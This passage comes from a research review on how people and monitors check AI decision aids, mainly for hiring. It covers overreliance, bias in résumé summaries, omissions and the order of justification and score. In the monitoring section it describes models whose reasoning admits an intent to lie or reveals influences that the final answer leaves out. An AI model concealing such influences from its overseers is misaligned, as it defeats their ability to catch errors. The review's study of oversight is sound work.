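The researchers also tried giving the case for the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed less often with doubtful recommendations, but they still had to work out the right answer when they suspected a recommendation was wrong, and their final accuracy did not significantly improve.

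### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people accept wrong advice partly because checking it takes too much effort. A person can do the task alone, check the AI's answer, or accept it unchecked. If checking an explanation takes as long as doing the task, people have little reason to check. They think this is why many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations. For instance, reading an explanation of an answer about a passage can take about as much effort as reading the passage.

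They tested the idea with mazes that each had four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Half of the 340 participants in the first study saw only the suggestion. The other half also saw the route drawn on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so anyone who followed the line could find the mistake.

The study measured overreliance, the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted. The drawn route made no notable difference in small and medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in the largest ones, which were 50 by 50 squares. The researchers had predicted a reduction in the medium mazes too, so the saving in effort may have to be large before people change their behaviour.

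Later studies varied how much effort it took to check an explanation. A route through a maze written out as "left, up, right" is harder to check than a line drawn on the maze, and a line that changes colour after crossing a wall is the easiest to check. Overreliance fell further when explanations were easier to follow. It also fell when the researchers paid more for correct answers, which suggests that people were weighing the effort against the reward.

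If this is right, a reviewer is more likely to check the wording of Yusuf's summary than her score for technical skill, which takes almost as much work to check as to award. Every wrong exit came with a route through a wall, but a wrong score in a staged decision won't necessarily come with a visibly wrong justification.

### Which flaws readers notice

Some errors in written reasoning are much easier to see than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one picture with a short description, a model's moral judgment of the situation, and the model's reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed an important point, introduced a contradiction, or added a detail that was not in the picture or the description. They then asked each person whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

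Participants reported an error in 69% of the texts with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39% of those with an omission. They also reported errors in 16% of the sound texts, so the 39% includes some lucky guesses. Omissions barely lowered participants' agreement with the judgment, which averaged 4.00 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.21 for sound reasoning. This is worrying because omissions were the most common fault when Park and colleagues examined the unaltered reasoning of six models.

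Phrases such as "it is evident that" also reduced the odds that a participant would report an error, by about 39% compared with more neutral phrases. The wording did not change how much participants said they trusted the system, so a survey about trust would have missed the effect. A company could reduce this problem by telling the model to write its justifications in a neutral tone.

People who agreed with the judgment also tended to report fewer errors. Agreement may have made them less careful, or noticing an error may have made them less inclined to agree. The researchers chose moral questions because readers have strong opinions about them and cannot look up the answers. Hiring decisions are hard to review for some of the same reasons.

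Dividing the reasoning into labelled parts does not necessarily make errors easier to find. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six formats for GPT-5's reasoning about arithmetic, factual and logical problems. They planted one error in some of the texts and asked 50 people to find it. The plain chain of thought, the least structured of the three formats below, gave the best results.

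| Format | Participants who preferred it | Planted errors located | Correct texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chain of thought | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |

Participants most often chose the series of smaller problems as the best format for finding errors, but it was also the format in which they most often saw errors that were not there. A reviewer who acts on such a false alarm may overturn a sound decision.

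The sample was too small to settle the question. Each person checked each format for errors only once, so the difference between 7.7% and 20.8% reflects only a handful of people. The comparison is also uneven for the factual problems, because the researchers could plant errors in only two of the formats. The problems had definite answers, and each text came from a single response or a short series of prompts, not from a pipeline with a combining rule. Still, a company cannot assume that staff who like a four-part record will find more mistakes in it.

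Rereading the model's text is also different from checking it. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), 77 people did three tasks with a chatbot that the researchers had primed with plausible misinformation. Participants who relied least on the chatbot tended to read the task carefully at the start, verify the response, and then work more independently. Those who relied on it most kept returning to the response. The study does not establish that these habits caused the difference, because careful people may both work this way and rely less on the chatbot.

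### Screening résumés with biased advice

In hiring, a reviewer often has the original applications and could in principle ignore the model. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) describes what 528 people did in that position. For each job, they had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. An earlier check with other participants had shown that four of the candidates were about equally qualified. The fifth lacked the qualifications. Two of the four qualified candidates were white, and the other two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the version. Names and memberships of student and cultural associations indicated race.

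The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations so they could control the bias. The table gives the results for well-paid jobs. Its last column is the estimated chance that a participant chose two white candidates and one other, rather than the reverse.

| Recommendations for well-paid jobs | Chance of a white majority |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| One white and one other candidate | 49% |
| White candidates favoured 74% of the time | 75% |
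| Only white candidates | 90% |
| Only candidates from the other group | 9% |

The recommendations influenced even people who considered them poor. When the AI recommended only candidates from the other group, these participants were 44.6% less likely to favour white candidates than they had been without advice.

Wilson and colleagues did not test whether visible steps help, because the recommendations came without reasons. But their experiment shows that a person with the full files and the power to disagree may still reproduce a model's bias. No single choice was clearly a mistake, because the candidates were equally good and following the advice was an easy way to break the tie. The bias is visible only across many choices. The participants were online volunteers, not recruiters whose team would work with the people they chose.

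Evidence from a real recruitment platform is more encouraging. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared recruiters searching a CV database by hand, automatic matching, and a combination of the two. Human recruiters produced lists that were fairer on gender than the automatic ones, and more human deliberation was associated with fairer results. The recruiters who searched by hand formed their own view of the candidates, whereas Wilson's participants saw the AI's picks alongside the résumés. But the studies also differ in the kind of bias, the time available and the system, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

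### Monitors with and without the reasoning

Few organisations could pay people to read every step of every decision, so a monitor may do some of the reading. Research on monitors mostly concerns AI systems that might take dangerous actions. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as whether a monitor can use a model's reasoning to determine that the model is taking such an action. This differs from faithfulness, because a monitor can catch a model that writes "I will lie to get access" without knowing whether the text reflects everything that led to the action.

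Reasoning can contain evidence that the answer lacks. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) studies models that pass text through the same layers repeatedly. Monitors that saw only the model's actions or final answers did much worse than monitors that read its reasoning, either alone or with the other messages. In some tasks, the prompt contained a cue that could influence the answer. In several selected responses from a small model (1.4 billion parameters), the reasoning openly connected the answer to the cue, but the final answer omitted this connection even though the prompt had asked for a brief explanation there. The researchers do not present these examples as typical or as evidence that the model meant to conceal anything.

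A justification, like those final answers, is written for a reader, and it may omit an influence that appears in the model's earlier reasoning. A company that stores the four steps but discards the chain of thought behind each one may therefore lose the more revealing record.

To find out what the reasoning adds, researchers have to compare the same monitor with and without it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) argues that preserving readable reasoning is worth the effort only if it makes a monitor materially better than one that watches actions alone. If the gap between the two shrinks, it could mean that the reasoning has become less informative or that monitoring without it has improved. Suppose that the invented company plants 100 errors in its decisions. A monitor finds 60 of them from the application and the verdict, and 70 when it also has the steps.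 If the number of false alarms stays the same, the company should consider whether catching ten more errors justifies producing the steps.

The steps can mislead a real monitor, much as they can mislead people, although an ideal monitor could never do worse with them than without them because it could ignore them. When Park and colleagues gave models the same error-finding task as their human participants, the models caught contradictions and invented details with high accuracy but were far less reliable at catching omissions. A monitor would therefore miss many of the same errors as a human reviewer.

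### What can a reader check a step against?

Many of these results fit the rule that a step helps when the reader can check it against something outside the step, and may mislead when it only adds persuasive text. Ought's developers had the papers and the right answers to check against, and people in the maze study could see the walls. The arguments for the logic questions offered no such check and made wrong advice more convincing.

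The beer reviews are an exception to this rule. The highlighted phrases were quotations from the review, which was on the same screen, yet they made people worse at rejecting wrong advice. Bansal and colleagues point out, in describing an early trial, that a participant could stop at a highlighted first sentence and miss a negative ending. An accurate quotation may not represent the whole text. For example, the justification for Yusuf's leadership score could quote a real sentence about a missed deadline and leave out the three projects that she delivered early.

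Contradictions and omissions are both exceptions to the rule. Readers can find contradictions without consulting anything else, and a monitor can find an admission in a model's reasoning the same way. Most of Park's participants missed omissions, even though they had the picture and description in front of them to compare with the text.

A more accurate rule would be that a step helps when an error leaves a visible mismatch and finding that mismatch takes much less work than making the decision again. The phrase "helped run a team" meets both conditions if the screen shows the original line beside it. But if the summary leaves out a budget that Yusuf managed, the reviewer has no phrase to compare with the file and will find the omission only by reading the file herself.

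## What can a summary hide or distort?

When the scoring calls receive only the summary, they cannot recover a fact it omits or correct an inaccurate phrase such as "helped run a team". One such error can lower several scores at once, and a reviewer may mistake their agreement for confirmation.

### How common are omissions?

Much of the evidence on omissions comes from medicine, where AI scribes draft a doctor's notes from a recorded consultation. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits of such notes in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors. *OmitEHR* (Lin, 2026) also describes omissions as the most common failure in model-written summaries of patient records.

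Clinicians also leave facts out of their notes. Fox and colleagues compared 98 notes with transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. In the larger of the two collections they used, missing facts made up 56% of the discrepancies.

Every summary leaves something out, so an omission is a fault only if the missing fact matters, and graders may disagree about which facts matter. When two advanced models graded the importance of the same medical details, they agreed little more often than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.18 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa was 0.66 for a different pair of models that had a written rubric. An employer could write its own rubric, which might require summaries to mention every budget the applicant managed and the size of every team.

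### The same résumé under eight names

In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) tested whether an applicant's name changes how language models summarise a résumé. They built 1,073 résumés from invented work histories and the US Department of Labor's standard descriptions of job tasks, and paired them with real job advertisements. Each résumé appeared under eight names, which suggested a man or a woman who was White, Black, Hispanic or Asian. Four models (GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B) wrote 982,656 summaries.

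Each summary had to have four sentences. The first three could contain only facts from the résumé, and the fourth explained how the applicant's experience suited the advertised job. The prompt told the models to write "the applicant" and "they". The first name was missing from 99.6% of the summaries, and none contained a surname or a gendered pronoun.

The factual sentences changed little with the name. They described a similar mix of tasks, and a program that checks sentences against a source rated most of them as supported for every name. The average tone of the summaries differed by less than 0.01 between groups on a scale from −1 to 1.

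The evaluative sentence varied more, mainly in extreme cases. The researchers used a trained classifier to measure its "agency", or how far it presents the applicant as someone who takes the initiative. The systematic review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (2025) reports a similar difference from earlier work, in which GPT-3.5 used more words for assertiveness and achievement in recommendation letters for men than for women.

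To separate the effect of the name from chance, Nghiem and colleagues ran every prompt twice with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a computer's random choices. They counted a difference in agency as large if it exceeded 95% of the differences between two runs under the same name. With Gemma, changing the name produced large differences about 1.9 times as often as changing the seed for the pair of groups most affected. The ratio was about 1.8 for Llama and 1.5 for Qwen. For GPT-4o-mini it was never above 1.06, so names changed its wording hardly more than chance did. No group was consistently described with more agency in the extreme cases.

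The differences can be hard for a reader to see. For one chief executive's job, Llama linked an applicant's experience to the ability to "direct staff, collaborate with the board, and communicate effectively with stakeholders". When the applicant's name was changed, it mentioned "staff management, organizational development, and fiscal accountability". The classifier scored the first sentence 0.08 for agency and the second 0.90. Evaluative sentences can also leave out facts. In a pair by GPT-4o-mini, one sentence credited the applicant with project management and the other did not mention it.

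### Scores based on the summaries

Nghiem and colleagues then used two models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma, as hiring managers. Each model scored 5,000 sets of eight versions that differed only in the name, rating competence, agency and overall fit from 1 to 10. The input was the résumé itself, the evaluative sentence alone, or the full four-sentence summary.

One measure of stability was the flip rate, or how often changing the name changed the decision at a pass mark of 6. The eight versions in a set form 28 pairs. If k versions pass, k(8 − k) pairs contain one pass and one fail, so the flip rate is k(8 − k)/28. If one version fails and the other seven pass, the flip rate is 25%. The table shows averages for the fit score, with summaries written by Gemma.

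| Judge | Text it scored | Sets with a gap of 2 points or more | Decision flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | résumé | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | evaluative sentence | 14.0% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | full summary | 5.9% | 4.4% |
| Gemma | résumé | 8.1% | 2.9% |
| Gemma | evaluative sentence | 20.6% | 10.2% |
| Gemma | full summary | 8.3% | 4.4% |

Scoring the résumé directly produced small but statistically clear differences between groups. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, average fit ranged from 5.50 for White men's names to 5.66 for the names of Black and Hispanic women. The gap shrank to 0.04 when the judge was given only the evaluative sentence and to 0.02 when it was given the full summary. Gemma's fit scores for the evaluative sentence still differed detectably between groups, but the effect was negligible. But individual results became much less stable when only the evaluative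 sentence was scored, as the table shows.

An audit of group averages can miss results that change with the name on a file. Suppose an employer runs 100 files under each of two names, Claire Bennett and Amina Yusuf. Ten files pass only as Bennett's, ten pass only as Yusuf's, and 40 pass under both names. Each name has a pass rate of 50%, so the audit finds no difference, although the result changed with the name in 20 files. To find those files, the auditor has to compare each file's results under the two names.

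Summarising does not always make decisions less stable. Decisions based on full summaries were more stable than those based on résumés for GPT-4o-mini, but less stable for Gemma. The low flip rate for GPT-4o-mini's full summaries may be partly due to higher scores. Its average fit score rose from about 5.6 for résumés to 7.0 for full summaries, which probably left fewer applicants close to the pass mark of 6. A company that switched from scoring résumés to scoring summaries would need to set its pass mark again.

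The evaluative sentence seems to affect scores even when the summary also includes the facts. Nghiem and colleagues looked at the 10% of sets in which the agency of this sentence varied most. GPT-4o-mini's scores for the full summary differed by at least two points in 15.2% of these sets, compared with 5.1% of the others. They conclude that the evaluative sentence acts as an anchor. However, they didn't have the judges score the three factual sentences alone, which may also have varied more in the same sets.

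It is also unclear how much of the instability comes from names. The hiring simulation compared different names but not repeated summaries under one name, so its flip rates include ordinary randomness. Names barely affected GPT-4o-mini's wording, yet its evaluative sentences also led to unstable scores. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, 13.7% of sets had a gap of at least two points, compared with 6.1% for the résumés. This suggests that much of the instability comes from basing a score on one freely worded sentence. But names seem to have some effect, because large differences in wording were generally less common between names from the same racial group than between names from different groups.

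Even random variation is a problem for an applicant who loses an interview because of it. Nghiem and colleagues argue, following a 2022 paper by Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, that systematic, arbitrary exclusion does harm even when no group fares worse than another.

The experiment was artificial in several ways. The résumés contained standard task descriptions, every applicant had a bachelor's degree, all the names in a racial group shared one surname, and model judges took the place of recruiters. Nghiem and colleagues think their results probably understate the bias in real hiring, because real résumés contain more signs of a person's background. This is plausible but untested. The four models are also small or old by current standards, and stronger ones may write and score more consistently.

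Huijzer and Chen (2025), in *Discrimination by LLMs*, also found that summaries reduced differences between groups. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o 70 types of request, such as loan applications and job offers, and varied the person's background, gender and age. When the models decided directly, they generally favoured women, younger people and African Americans. These differences almost disappeared when a model first summarised each request, code masked the demographic words, and the model decided from what remained. This is some evidence for removing names from a summary before the scoring call, but Huijzer and Chen compared only group averages, so they would not have detected instability in individual cases.

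### Summaries of care records

A summary can also consistently favour one group. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took descriptions of 617 older people's needs from a London local authority's records. Rickman used Llama 3 to make a male and a female version of each, and code to discard pairs that did not match in structure and length. Llama 3, Google's Gemma and two 2019 models, BART and T5, then summarised both versions at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries.

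Llama 3's summaries showed no significant gender differences, but Gemma's played down women's health problems. They used terms for physical health 15,065 times for men and 14,391 times for women, and terms for mental health 3,623 and 3,351 times. These totals differ by only 5% and 8%, but individual pairs could differ much more:

| Gemma's summary of the male version | Gemma's summary of the female version |
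|---|---|
| "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19" | "subsequent health complications" |
| "a complex medical history" | "a medical history" |
| "a serious fall and fractured bone" | "current situation and her healthcare needs" |

Gemma also tended to begin summaries about women by describing the document, as in "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs", but to begin summaries about men with the man himself. The word "text" appeared 5,042 times in the summaries about women and 2,726 times in those about men.

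These differences arose mainly because the models left information out. Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases where a model had added a diagnosis that was not in the source. A summary of a woman's record could therefore be accurate in every detail and still make her seem to need less help than a man with the same record.

Two automatic measures of tone rated Gemma's summaries of women as more positive. Local authorities allocate care according to need, so a more positive summary could lead to fewer services for women, whereas in hiring it would look like a bias in their favour. Rickman did not measure care decisions, and care workers who meet the person may correct a misleading first impression. The records were also short, at no more than 500 words. Because Gemma and Llama 3 differed, an organisation has to test the model it uses.

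### What each check can catch

Nghiem and colleagues recommend separating factual extraction from evaluation, for example by using one call for the facts and another for the evaluative sentence. If the scoring call then received only the facts, the evaluative sentence could not affect the score. They did not test scores based on the facts alone, so it is unknown how much this would help. The factual sentences could still leave out a budget or contain a phrase such as "helped run".

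An extractive summary contains only sentences or phrases copied from the source, which prevents rewording. Code can confirm that every phrase appears in the source, but the model still chooses what to copy. Huijzer and Chen tried instructing the model to write extractive summaries, but reported no reduction in bias because they had found so little bias in the summaries to begin with.

A less restrictive method lets the model use its own words but has it cite a passage for each sentence. A screen can then show the summary's "helped run a team" beside the file's "Ran a team of six". It could also highlight the parts of the file that no sentence cites, so a reviewer can check them.

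Many of the highlighted passages will be unimportant. Lin addresses this by training a model on summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were in wide use. The model learns which sentences of a patient's record clinicians tend to include, then flags important sentences that a new summary does not cover. The whole check costs between 3 and 13 cents per summary and takes less than 20 seconds. A hiring version would learn from recruiters' past notes, so it might overlook the same things they did.

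Checking whether the source supports each sentence of a summary can catch invented qualifications. Nghiem and colleagues used the program MiniCheck for this, and one of them reviewed 50 sentences it flagged. Forty were acceptable paraphrases, seven added mild evaluation, and three made claims that the résumé did not support. Relying on such a program would therefore produce many false alarms. The check also can't detect omissions, and the phrase "subsequent health complications" would probably pass it.

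Asking a model judge whether anything is missing from a summary does not work well. Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of clinical notes, each a correct note and a copy with one error. They measured how reliably eight judge designs gave the flawed copy the lower score, where 0.5 is chance. The results ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for additions and alterations, but only from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. They think this is because a missing fact leaves no text for the judge to examine.

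Judges did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether the note contained each one. Using separate calls for this, they flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the complete notes. Using a single call, they flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, at roughly a tenth of the cost. Both methods missed most of the flawed notes, and both failed when a fact missing from one part of the note appeared in another. Expert reviewers may do better. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, unlike the members of the public in Park's experiment.

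Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, look for omissions by changing the source. They take a source X and replace one fact to make a second version, X′, for example by changing "three quarters" to "two thirds". A language model then calculates how probable the unchanged summary S is with each source:

Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′)

Here ℓ is the average log-probability of the summary's tokens (words or parts of words). If the summary contains the fact, it should fit the altered source less well, so Δ should be large. A small Δ suggests that the summary omits the fact.

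On 80 pairs of meeting summaries, this method reached an AUC of 0.76–0.83, depending on the model, when it averaged over several replacements. The best comparison method, which did not alter the source, reached 0.64. However, rewording the source without changing its meaning also affected the probabilities. Correcting for this effect lowered the AUC of a simpler version, which used one replacement, from 0.71–0.78 to 0.59–0.62. The method also needs someone to choose the fact to test.

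Rerunning the summary with a different random seed can reveal cases where small changes of wording affect the score. Of the sets where changing the name made a large difference to the evaluative sentence, 72% to 88% were also unstable when only the seed changed, compared with about a fifth of all sets. An employer could therefore find many unstable cases without knowing anything about the applicants' backgrounds, and send them to a reviewer.

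Nghiem and colleagues suggest that a single repeat would find about three-quarters of the name-sensitive cases. This is probably too high, because they counted a set as unstable if the two runs differed greatly under any of the eight names, which takes 16 summaries to establish. Two summaries under the applicant's own name would find fewer of these cases. Repetition also misses consistent bias, because every repeat will agree.

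## Should the justification come before the score or after it?

The invented company's pipeline scores each criterion and then writes the justification. In Boos's filter for journal submissions, each model justifies a rating before giving it. A justification written after the score can't have influenced it, and reversing the order can change the score.

### What the order guarantees

A language model normally writes from left to right, and each new word depends on the text before it. Let x be the context at the start, q a score and j its justification. The probability that the model writes a particular score and justification is:

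Score first: P(q | x) · P(j | x, q)

Justification first: P(j | x) · P(q | x, j)

The vertical bar means "given". When the score comes first, it depends only on x. If the model gives Amina Yusuf a 2 for leadership and then writes three sentences about the phrase "helped run a team", those sentences cannot have produced the 2, because they came after it. They may still describe the grounds for the score correctly, since the model may have responded to that phrase when it chose the score, but the order does not guarantee this.

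If the model writes the justification first, the text can influence the score, but the decision may have begun before the text. If Yusuf's name already inclines the model towards a low score, the model may pick out the weakest evidence in her file, and the score will then fit that evidence. Finding out whether the model uses its justification at all requires experiments that alter the text.

The order on the page can also differ from the order of the reasoning. Many current models write a long chain of thought before their visible answer, so a score at the top of the output may still follow extensive reasoning. Diffusion language models can also depart from the written order, because they fill in and revise a whole passage over several rounds. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) tests them with a reasoning-first prompt and an answer-first prompt.

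### Summaries with irrelevant labels

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested whether irrelevant labels sway model judges, and whether fixing the evidence before scoring makes the judges steadier. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared pairs of summaries of the same document. In most of the experiments, a language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so they differed little in quality. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties.

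The labels presented one summary as the work of a language model and the other as the work of an older program that extracts sentences. The researchers showed the judges "true" labels, swapped labels, meaningless badges or no labels. (For the paraphrases, even the "true" labels were only a convention.) In a further test, the judge decided under swapped labels and then learned the correct ones. Each judge worked under three protocols:

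- **Direct verdict.** The judge chooses the better summary or declares a tie, and explains its choice in two to four sentences.
- **Criteria-guided verdict.** The judge does the same, with an instruction to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency.
- **Fixed notes.** The judge first writes notes on each criterion, quoting the passages that support them, and gives no verdict. It may not change the notes afterwards. It then scores both summaries from 0 to 5 on each criterion, using only the notes, and the totals settle the verdict.

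| Protocol | Ties without labels | Verdicts changed after the labels were corrected | Shift towards a padded summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 0% | 76–85% | 4–11 points |
| Criteria-guided verdict | 71–84% | 76–82% | 9–14 points |
| Fixed notes | 82–94% | 5–22% | 0–2 points |

The labels had a large effect on the first two protocols. With the direct prompt, Gemma-2-9B chose the first summary in 540 of 1,000 comparisons without labels, and every time when a label credited that summary to a language model. Labels reduced its ties from 840 to 215 with the criteria-guided prompt, but only from 937 to 925 with fixed notes.

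The labels also affected the explanations. Where a label left the verdict unchanged, about 43% of Mistral-7B's explanations still used language that matched the label. The share was 25% to 35% for Llama-3.1-8B and no more than about 10% for the other three models.

For the last column of the table, the researchers padded one summary with redundant text. The criteria-guided judge did worse than the direct one, perhaps because a list of criteria offers more ways to reward length, for example by mistaking it for completeness. A confident tone had a similar effect. Naming the criteria is therefore not enough to make a judge score only on the evidence.

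### Problems with the label experiment

Tapwal and colleagues describe the criteria-guided judge as writing notes and scores before it decides. But the prompt printed in their paper includes no instruction to write either, and its output format puts the verdict before the explanation. If they used that prompt, both of the less stable protocols put the verdict first, and the study has no ordinary reason-first judging to compare them with. The fixed-notes protocol also adds quotations, numerical scores and separate turns, any of which could explain its stability.

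The fixed-notes judge called most pairs ties regardless of the labels, which was usually the right answer. These pairs cannot show whether it would still pick a clearly better summary, or whether the protocol mainly makes a judge more likely to call ties.

The figures for corrected labels count any change of verdict, in either direction. With the direct prompt, Mistral-7B chose the first summary in all 1,000 comparisons under true labels and in all 1,000 under swapped labels, yet it changed 76% of its verdicts after the correction. If these were the same comparisons, the changes led away from the verdict it gives when given the true labels from the start. Some judges may change their answer simply because they are told that the earlier information was wrong. To check this, the researchers could have asked the judges to reconsider without giving them new labels.

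The study's main measure of the labels' influence is also misleading, because it ignores how many verdicts changed. It divides the increase in verdicts that the label favours by the total increase across all outcomes that became more common (the first summary, the second or a tie). For Qwen2.5-7B, true labels raised the favoured verdict by 29 percentage points with the direct prompt, where the measure is 1.00, and by only one point with fixed notes, where it is still about 0.77. For Llama-3.1-8B, the measure is slightly lower with the criteria-guided prompt than with the direct one (0.91 against 1.00), although the labels shifted more verdicts with the criteria-guided prompt (55 points against 39).

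Tapwal and colleagues acknowledge that they don't report confidence intervals or variation between repeated runs. With 1,000 comparisons per model, chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 5–22% and 76–85%, but it could explain a difference between 80% and 82%.

### Enforcing the lock

Fixing the notes prevents the judge from rewriting its evidence to suit a verdict, but a label can still influence the notes because the judge sees the labels while writing. As printed, the prompt also contains the document, both summaries and the labels, so the requirement to base scores on the notes is only an instruction. In He and colleagues' experiments, an instruction to disregard a factor removed less than half of its influence.

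The invented company could enforce the rule in code. Let x′ be the file without the applicant's name and nk the notes on criterion k:

nk = Note(k, x′)

qk = Score(k, nk)

Code would check that every quotation appears in the file, store the notes, and pass them to the scoring call as its only evidence about the applicant. But the model could still choose its quotations selectively.

### The case for answering first

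Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Thinking" to "Justifying"*, recommend the opposite order. Their prompt, SEF (Structured Explainability Framework), borrows from legal writing and from the military rule of putting the bottom line up front. The model must give its answer, list two or three facts from the source, explain how they support the answer, and restate the answer as a conclusion.

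The argument for putting the score first is that finding an answer and defending it are different activities. Mathematicians publish polished proofs that may look nothing like the route they took to a result, but the order of discovery doesn't matter because readers can check each line. The analogy is weaker for a leadership score, because different selections of true facts could support either a 2 or a 4. Readers who can't check the score themselves have more reason to ask how the model reached it.

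Qian and colleagues tested SEF on four sets of yes-or-no questions about consumer contracts, hearsay evidence, medical research (PubMedQA) and financial news. The table gives average accuracy for four models with 12 to 14 billion parameters.

| Prompt | All four tasks | PubMedQA | Hearsay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.9% | 86.1% | 49.5% |
| Chain of thought | 78.6% | 80.5% | 49.7% |
| SEF | 83.9% | 89.5% | 54.5% |
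| SEF without its instructions on presentation | 51.0% | 47.8% | 53.8% |

The first column gives each task equal weight, so the 94 hearsay questions count as much as the 1,000 medical ones. SEF's largest advantage over chain of thought is nine points, on the medical questions.

This is evidence that the whole prompt works well, but not that it works because the answer comes first. SEF asks for the answer both before and after the analysis, so the model can change its answer, and Qian and colleagues do not report how often it did. They tested versions with parts of the prompt removed, but none changed only the position of the answer from the beginning to the end. Removing the instructions to put the answer first and last lowered performance by 5.1 points, while removing the separate conclusion lowered it by 22.5.

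The last row of the table is also hard to interpret. Without the instructions on presentation, accuracy on the financial questions fell to 35.1%, below the roughly 50% expected from guessing. Some of the loss probably came from outputs in which the grading program could not find a clear answer.

Besides accuracy, the order may affect how easily people can read the answer and spot errors in it. An answer at the top clearly helps a busy reader, but the model can still write its verdict last and have code display it first. Qian and colleagues expect the format to make errors easier to spot but did not test this with readers, and Lim's participants often reported errors in sound reasoning when it was in a structured format. Qian and colleagues also warn that a structured defence may make a wrong answer more convincing.

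The third quality is faithfulness, which the study does not measure in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. Three of its measures are called faithfulness, but they count technical terms, phrases such as "based on", and details such as numbers and quotations. An invented justification could get full marks on all three. Across 90,608 outputs from all the prompts, these measures and three measures of presentation correlated with correct answers at 0.20 to 0.42. They may help to flag doubtful outputs, but they cannot be used to determine what produced an answer.

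### Grading with the fields reversed

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, isolated the effect of order more cleanly. Their judges decided whether an answer to a medical or scientific question met a given criterion, and responded in JSON, a format of named fields that code can read. One prompt put the explanation before the verdict, another put it after, and a third asked for no explanation. The rest of the task stayed the same.

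Putting the verdict before the justification gave the highest accuracy in five of eight settings. It also made the judges more lenient, so they correctly passed more of the answers that met a criterion but wrongly passed more of those that did not. An employer that reversed the order of the two in its scoring prompt might therefore have to reset its pass mark.

The researchers also used the judges' verdicts to train small language models, and a stronger model then graded the results. Verdict-first judging led to the best trained model in 12 of 16 comparisons. With the weaker judge, which had 3 billion parameters, verdict-first training beat explanation-first training in all eight comparisons, by up to 0.044 on a scale with a maximum of 1. With a judge of 20 billion parameters, the two orders never differed by more than 0.017, and neither was consistently better. Zhang and colleagues suggest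 that a weak judge may write a mistaken explanation and then follow it. Their reference verdicts came from a majority vote of three stronger models, so "accuracy" here means agreement with those models, not with people.

Explanations also matched their verdicts more often when they came second, in seven of eight settings. The study counts this as better quality, but rationalisation would produce the same result, because a model that has already given a verdict can write an explanation to fit it. A mismatch can be useful to a reviewer because it shows that something has gone wrong, as when the justification praises Yusuf's leadership but the score is 2. Such a warning is less likely when the justification is written second.

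*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), which needed hundreds of thousands of scores from the open model OLMo2-32B, compared the two orders with human ratings in a smaller test. The scores agreed better with human annotations when the model gave them before the explanation. Because later text could not alter the score, generation could also stop there, which cut the output from about 150 tokens to 10. A company that reads only the scores could save money the same way, but it would have no justifications to inspect.

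### Answers that take working out

The results are different for mathematics and logic, where a model often cannot find the answer without intermediate steps. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) compared several ways of getting GPT-4o-mini to give structured answers to hard mathematics problems. When the only requirement was valid JSON, accuracy was 51%, nine points below an ordinary chain of thought, which was not a statistically significant difference. Accuracy fell to 10% when the software forced the model to respond by filling in a function's inputs, which it did without reasoning first.

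A required field can also make a model work in a better order. *The Format Tax* (2026) reports that two models, GPT-5.4-nano and Grok-4.1-fast, did 4 to 13 percentage points better on logic puzzles with a structured format. These were exceptions among the study's results. When the models could choose their own layout, they often filled in a table before working through the clues, and early mistakes spread. A JSON field for reasoning made them go through the clues first.

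*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar problem with STAR, a prompt that guides the model's reasoning through a set structure. Instructions to begin with the conclusion removed the benefit of the structure. The paper attributes this to the model committing to an answer before writing the reasoning that should inform it.

One explanation for the difference is that a judge can often assess a short text against a single criterion in one step, whereas a puzzle takes several dependent steps. Hiring criteria include both kinds. A model might rate the clarity of Yusuf's cover letter without written reasoning, but to work out her years of relevant experience it has to combine dates, allow for overlapping jobs and decide which jobs count. None of these studies tested this distinction within one task.

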